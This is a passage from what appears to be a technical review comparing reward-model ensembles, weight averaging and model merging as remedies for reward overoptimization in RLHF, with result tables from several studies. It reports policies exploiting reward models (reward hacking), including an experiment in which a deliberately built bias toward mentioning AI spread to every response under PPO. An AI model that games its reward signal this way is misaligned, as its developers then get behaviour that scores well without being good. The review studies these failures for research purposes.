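| Merged with a code model | 71.8% | 84.3% | not tested |

The math models helped most on mathematics, which suggests that the merge transferred specific knowledge. Accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat comparisons fell by two to three points, from 47.6%. On programming problems, merging with the code model left the best-of-16 result unchanged at 17.2%. Lin and colleagues also repeated the math merge with a reward model based on Mistral. Its math accuracy rose from 55% to 85%, but its best-of-16 result improved by only 2.4 points, so a large gain on fixed comparisons can bring a small gain in the answers a developer selects.

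Accuracy fell when λ was large, and the team recommends values between 0.2 and 0.5. Tuning λ requires a small validation set from the domain, so they tested whether finetuning the reward model on that set would work as well. Finetuning on a small set of math comparisons raised RewardBench math accuracy by only 0.5 points, compared with 11 to 17 points from merging.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, used the same idea to build a reward model that can judge answers about images. They merged an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can read images with an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained only on text. Both descend from the same Llama 3.1 model, so they could merge the language layers and keep the first model's image encoder and the reward model's output layer.

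They compared plain averaging with task arithmetic, which works on the changes that finetuning made. With W₀ as the common ancestor's weights,

W = W₀ + λ·(W_vision − W₀) + λ·(W_reward − W₀)

At λ = 0.5 this is the plain average, which keeps half of each model's changes. Setting λ = 1 keeps all of them. On VL-RewardBench, a set of comparisons about images, the vision model got 42.9% of the comparisons right and the text reward model 38.9%, both worse than guessing. Plain averaging reached 51.0%, task arithmetic 57.9%, and task arithmetic after randomly dropping part of the changes and rescaling the rest 59.7%. The best method differed between benchmarks. Without the images, accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell by 11 to 15 points, so the merged models were using them.

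Neither team trained a policy against its merged model, and both cited limited computing resources and reinforcement learning's sensitivity to its settings as reasons. Their results show that merging can improve a reward model's judgments of answers it previously judged badly, but a policy might still exploit the merged model as easily as before. Both teams also warn that merging doesn't remove biases inherited from the original models.

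### Rewarded soups

Developers or users may want different things from the same language model. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a developer mixes several rewards in chosen proportions and trains one policy per mixture. Covering the mixtures of two rewards in steps of 10% takes 11 training runs, and covering those of three rewards takes 66.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training one policy per reward and averaging the policies' weights afterwards. (Alexandre Ramé later led the work on WARM.) For two rewards the merged policy is

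θ = (1 − λ)·θ₁ + λ·θ₂

and the developer can change λ without further training. The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarized news, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The merged policies scored better than a straight line between the two specialists would predict, and close to policies trained separately on each mixture. One measure of the remaining gap to ideal trade-offs, where lower is better, was 0.367 for the soups and 0.340 for separate training on news. On Reddit posts the soups did slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186.

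The method doesn't protect against overoptimization during training, because each policy optimizes its own reward unchecked. Averaging may dilute a bad behavior that only one policy learned, but not one that both learned. The paper acknowledges that a policy can exploit its reward, and suggests only that soups could reduce the effect of some badly designed rewards.

Later work has mostly changed how developers merge the policies. *MapReduce LoRA* (2025) trained image generators on separate rewards, averaged them, and restarted training from the average. Between the first and third rounds, an equal merge's score for following the prompt rose from 0.85 to 0.91, and its score for predicted human preference rose from 22.55 to 22.77. Restarting from a common point may help by keeping the separately trained models close enough to average. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) estimated the merging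 weights for each group of users from that group's choices between pairs of responses.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a production use of this approach. A company trained three policies from one checkpoint of its self-hosted model, one each for following instructions, calling functions and general requests. Training on all three rewards at once had made the model worse at following strict instructions. The company merged the policies in two steps and chose the merging weights by grid search.

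### When merging fails

The first condition is that the models share a starting point. Every successful merge above combined models derived from one pretrained network. Some researchers have tried reordering the units of separately trained networks before averaging them, but in 2023 Rame and colleagues described the results as moderate.

Models that start from the same weights can still drift too far apart to average well. In the CLIP experiments, runs with a high learning rate ended up far from the starting weights, and averages that included them could be worse than the individual runs. But averaging models that are too similar adds little. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging two runs helped more when the runs had moved in directions closer to perpendicular. Moderate learning rates worked best for both weight averaging and ensembles. Unlike ensembles, weight averaging did not improve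 calibration, so it doesn't give better estimates of uncertainty.

Merging can also fail on a skill that the finetuning didn't target. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, found that HPSv3, an image reward model, was 16.6 points worse than its base model at matching captions with arrangements of objects. To see whether merging could restore such skills, they finetuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on image preferences and averaged it with its base in varying proportions. Preference accuracy stayed above the straight line between the two models' accuracies, as linear mode connectivity would predict, but the unmerged reward model was still the most accurate. Accuracy on visual understanding fell below the line, especially when the finetuned model had a small share, and a test on preference comparisons alone would have missed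 this drop.

Weak members can make an averaged model worse even when all the members are compatible, as in the uniform soup of CLIP models. The greedy recipe can exclude weak members only if they perform poorly on the validation data.

Reward models with opposing goals are harder still to merge, since neither is the weak one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that preference models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. *SPO* (2024) merged a helpful and a harmless reward model with equal weights, and the result performed poorly on both goals. Averaging would have this effect if one model gave a point for complying with a risky request and the other took a point away, because the two would cancel out. When *SPO* merged two policies instead, the harmless one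 dominated.

These failures could occur even if the weights were compatible. *Merge and Guide* (2025) merged models that predict the reward of a partly written response. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the merged model offered nearly the same trade-offs as averaging the separate models' predictions. A merged model can therefore perform poorly because it closely matches an average that is itself inaccurate.

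Training one model on all the data doesn't always solve the problem either. In *AutoMixAlign* (2025), policies trained on an adaptive mixture of tasks scored higher on average than every merge of specialist policies in two of three setups. In the third setup, one merge beat one of the two adaptive methods. But in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness did not consistently match the specialists.

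## How ensembles and averaged models fare in other groups' experiments

Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles greatly reduced overoptimization, and Ramé and colleagues found that averaging weights delayed it. Other groups have since tested both methods, usually as baselines for their own remedies. The policies in these studies have 1 to 8 billion parameters, and two of the studies date from 2026.

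### Five reward models against one

The widest comparison comes from Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. They proposed a penalty based on the last layer of the policy's network. Add up the absolute values of the numbers that enter this layer and subtract the same sum for the numbers that leave it. The result is the layer's "energy loss", which rose during reinforcement learning and rose most on responses that exploited the reward model. Their method therefore trains on

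r(x, y) − η · |energy loss before training − energy loss now|

One group tested a method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, with reward models built on the same supervised model and trained on human comparisons. The group trained two kinds of baseline: ensembles of five reward models, combined using the mean, the minimum or the variance rule, and a WARM model averaged from six reward models. GPT-4 judged every pair of responses in both orders.

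Every comparison was between the new method and a baseline, so no two baselines were compared directly. The table gives the new method's margin over each baseline (wins minus losses, in percentage points). A smaller margin means a stronger baseline.

| Opponent | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 63 | 58 | 48 | 72 | 60 |
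| One reward model | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 | 62 |
| One reward model, tuned KL penalty | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 | 36 |
| Five, mean | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 | 46 |
| Five, minimum | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 | 36 |
| Five, variance rule | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 | 36 |
| WARM, six averaged | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 | 35 |
| One InfoRM model | 19 | 28 | 14 | 13 | 19 |

A policy trained against one ordinary reward model did about as badly as the policy it started from. Ensembles and WARM clearly helped. The mean of five scores cut the margin by 16 points, and the minimum, the variance rule and WARM each cut it by about 25.

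One reward model with a well-chosen KL penalty did just as well as an ensemble, with a fifth of the compute for scoring. On harmless dialogue it did much better than any ensemble. The two methods could work together, but this experiment doesn't show how well, because the ensembles apparently ran without a KL penalty. The paper says they used ordinary PPO, which it lists separately from PPO with a KL penalty. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, performance without a KL penalty eventually declined even under conservative rules for combining scores, and a small penalty fixed the problem.

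No rule was best on every task. The minimum was the strongest ensemble rule on helpful dialogue and AlpacaFarm and the weakest on summaries. The win rates have no error bars, so some of these reversals may be noise.

InfoRM, from an earlier paper by largely the same team, is a single reward model trained to discard information that doesn't help it predict preferences. It was a stronger opponent than every ensemble on all four datasets. Miao and colleagues also used InfoRM to detect responses that exploit a reward model, which tend to be outliers in InfoRM's internal representation. Ensembles and WARM produced fewer outliers than a single reward model, but some remained.

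### Three small reward models against one larger one

Miao and colleagues gave their ensembles five times as many parameters as a single reward model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead used three smaller models to keep the total size comparable to that of a single model. They followed the design of Zhang and colleagues, whose ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models did about as well as one 7-billion-parameter model.

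Their own method works on groups of responses to the same prompt. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error in the sign pushes the policy the wrong way. The method calculates how much the reward model's output layer would have to change to flip the sign. It gives less weight to responses whose sign a small change would flip, and can reverse their effect.

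A gold model labeled the training comparisons and judged the final policies. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the two smallest policies and GPT-4.1 nano for the others. The table shows how often each policy's response beat a human-written reference. The ensemble used the variance rule.

| Task and base model | Before training | One reward model | Three smaller reward models |
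|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

On summaries, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model in all four settings, by 7 to 26 points. With Pythia 1B, the policy ended up worse than it started, and larger ensemble members did not help. On AlpacaFarm, training against the single reward model made the policy worse, while training against the ensemble left it about where it began.

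The ensemble results for the last four rows come from a single training seed, and results for one reward model varied by 2 to 7 points between seeds. The design also put the ensemble at a disadvantage, because it had only three members, fewer than the four or five that worked best for Coste and colleagues, and because labels taken directly from a gold model contain little of the random noise that averaging removes. Still, the result agrees with the earlier evidence that several small reward models are a poor substitute for one larger one.

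### Accuracy on fixed comparisons, and a test with reversed labels

Sun and colleagues trained five reward models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and compared the combining rules on RewardBench. Their own model gives each response a mean and a standard deviation.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Safety | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 82.9% | 75.3% | 48.8% |
| Five, mean | 84.8% | 78.6% | 50.2% |
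| Five, variance rule | 84.0% | 76.0% | 49.6% |
| Five, minimum | 82.4% | 73.9% | 47.8% |
| Multi-head ensemble (BRME) | 81.4% | 74.3% | 52.7% |
| Sun and colleagues' model | 84.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% |

On RewardBench, the mean of the ensemble's scores did 1.9 points better than a single model, and the minimum did half a point worse. The benchmark has about 3,000 comparisons, so a half-point difference could easily be due to chance.

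If the five models had different zero points, the lowest-scoring model would decide the ranking on each prompt, which could explain why taking the minimum score brought no improvement. BRME was less accurate overall than a single ordinary model but the most accurate on hard chat comparisons.

Sun and colleagues also reversed increasing shares of the training labels. A measure of label noise should rise until half of the labels are reversed and then fall, because fully reversed labels are consistent again. Their model's uncertainty followed this pattern, but the standard deviation of the five models and BRME's uncertainty did not.

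This is a weaker criticism of ensembles than it seems, because the test measured uncertainty and doesn't show whether the ensemble protected a policy from the reversed labels. Disagreement between the models reflects a lack of data, not noisy labels. If half of the labels are reversed, five models can all correctly learn that the data favors neither response, and they will agree. An ensemble can also average out the effects of random noise even if it can't measure how noisy the labels were.

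They then trained policies with their own model's uncertainty as a penalty, and report a higher peak win rate during training than with any of the other uncertainty-aware reward models.

### A bias that arrives together with quality

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied errors that all lean in the same direction, unlike reversed labels. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy so that, on prompts containing the words "can you", it wrote either a good response that kept mentioning AI or a poor response that didn't, with roughly equal probability.

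GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst responses to each prompt formed a training comparison. Only the preferred response mentioned AI in 41% of the comparisons, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it preferred the response without "AI" 79% of the time when two responses had similar content. Twenty crowd workers who labeled 1,000 prompts produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%.

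A comparison records which response won but not why, so the reward model learned to reward mentions of AI as well as quality. Under PPO with a small KL penalty, the share of responses that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%.

The team repeated the experiment with WARM, InfoRM and RRM. RRM (robust reward model) trains on extra comparisons in which the losing response was written for a different prompt. A win means that GPT-4.1 chose the trained policy's response over the initial policy's, and a tie counts as half a win.

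| Reward model under PPO | Highest share of responses mentioning AI | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

The bias toward mentioning AI grew much faster with WARM than with InfoRM or RRM, but the judge also rated WARM's responses by far the best. Good responses from this policy nearly always mentioned AI, so any reward model that favors quality will also spread the bias. Hahm and colleagues confirmed this with four published reward models that gave lower scores to responses with the word "AI" in controlled pairs. Best-of-n with these models still selected more responses that mentioned AI as n grew. The 100% figure therefore isn't enough to show a defect in weight averaging. In best-of-n, WARM, InfoRM and RRM amplified the bias about equally.

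In a separate test, the team removed the difference in quality by generating pairs of similar responses to 1,000 new prompts, one with the word "AI" and one without. The single reward model preferred the version with "AI" in 76.9% of pairs, and WARM preferred it in 96.8%.

On average, the version with the word scored 0.61 higher under the single model and 0.64 higher under WARM, so the bonus hardly changed. If the score differences follow a normal distribution, a bonus of 0.61 that wins 76.9% of pairs implies a standard deviation of about 0.83. The same calculation gives 0.35 for WARM. Averaging the weights apparently removed more than half of the variation around the bonus without reducing the bonus itself, so the version with the word won nearly every pair. The feature argument for WARM implies this result for a cue that every run learns. Averaging scores should have a similar effect, although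 Hahm and colleagues did not test a score ensemble.

The setting is artificial in one important way, because the team deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the policy. When they trained reward models on the same biased data but used them on two smaller policies without that link, the share of responses mentioning AI rose only from 10% to 21% and from 11% to 15%. They did not repeat this test with WARM. But mixing the biased comparisons into ordinary human preference data at a rate of only 5% was enough for best-of-n to amplify the bias about as much as with the original biased dataset.

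### The results side by side

| Study | Ensemble or averaged model | Policy and judge | Tuning | Result against one reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | Three 3B models with a variance penalty; five adapters | 7B; GPT-4 and people | Better of two adapter versions reported | Three models about equal to one 7B model; adapters much worse |
| Miao and colleagues (2025) | Five 8B models under three rules; WARM with six | 8B; GPT-4 | Three values of λ | All better than one model without a KL penalty; none better on average than one with a tuned penalty |
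| Sun and colleagues (2025) | Five 8B models under three rules | No policy; accuracy on RewardBench | λ fixed at 0.5 | Mean +1.9 points, variance rule +1.1, minimum −0.5 |
| Ono and colleagues (2026) | Three smaller models, variance rule | 1B to 3B; 8B reward model or GPT-4.1 nano | Settings chosen by gold-model win rate, as for every method | Worse on four summary settings, better on two AlpacaFarm settings |
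| Hahm and colleagues (2026) | WARM | 7B; GPT-4.1 | Same PPO set-up as the single model | Bias reached 100% with both; WARM preferred the biased word more consistently |

The gain from ensembles and WARM depends mostly on the single reward model they are compared with. Both look strong against a model of the same size with no KL penalty. The advantage disappears when the single model has a good KL penalty, and can reverse when it is larger than each member.

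The mean did best on Sun and colleagues' fixed comparisons and was the strongest ensemble rule in Fu and Xue's PPO tests, which used a KL penalty. It was the weakest in Miao and colleagues' experiment, which apparently had no KL penalty. Conservative rules seem to help when little else restrains the policy, as Coste and colleagues also found. The minimum is the least predictable rule. It was the best ensemble rule on two of Miao and colleagues' datasets but no better than a single model in Sun and colleagues' test.

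These studies fit the view that ensembles help with random errors and fail on systematic ones, but they don't test it directly. Hahm and colleagues tested only WARM on a systematic error. Miao and colleagues used human labels, which contain both kinds of error, so their results can't separate the two. A direct test would add random error to one copy of the labels and the same amount of systematic error to another, train the same ensemble design on each copy, and then train policies against each ensemble.

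### How far to trust a rival's baseline

Most of these teams were promoting another method and had more reason to tune it than to tune the ensembles. Miao and colleagues tried eight values of their coefficient η and three of the ensemble's λ. In their KL experiments on AlpacaFarm, their method's margin over a single reward model was 31 points at the best of five KL coefficients and 49 at the worst. That 18-point difference, from changing one setting, is about as large as the gap between the mean and the minimum on the same dataset.

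Some choices in these experiments probably made the ensembles perform worse. Sun and colleagues took λ = 0.5 from Coste and colleagues' paper instead of tuning it for their own reward models. Ramé and colleagues varied the learning rate and dropout between runs to make WARM's members differ, whereas Miao and colleagues list one learning rate for all their reward models. If the WARM members also used that rate, they varied less, so averaging them could help less.

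The judge can also favor one side. Miao and colleagues told GPT-4 that a good response to a harmless question should be relevant and address the query directly. Their energy-loss penalty is meant to protect relevance, so the instruction could inflate their method's margin over every opponent, though it should distort the ranking of the opponents less.

Weak tuning can't explain every poor result in these experiments. Ono and colleagues selected every method's settings in the same way, and the ensemble still did worse than a single reward model on summaries. Hahm and colleagues weren't proposing a competing reward model, although their argument is stronger if existing remedies fail.

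All of these tests also used the kind of ensemble whose members share the most errors. Zhang et al., Miao et al. and Sun et al. each built their ensemble members on a single base model. None of them tested separately pretrained members, so the disappointing results apply to ensembles that take little compute to make.

Ono and colleagues used a gold model to choose λ, but most developers don't have one, so a lightly tuned baseline may be closer to ordinary practice than a carefully tuned one.
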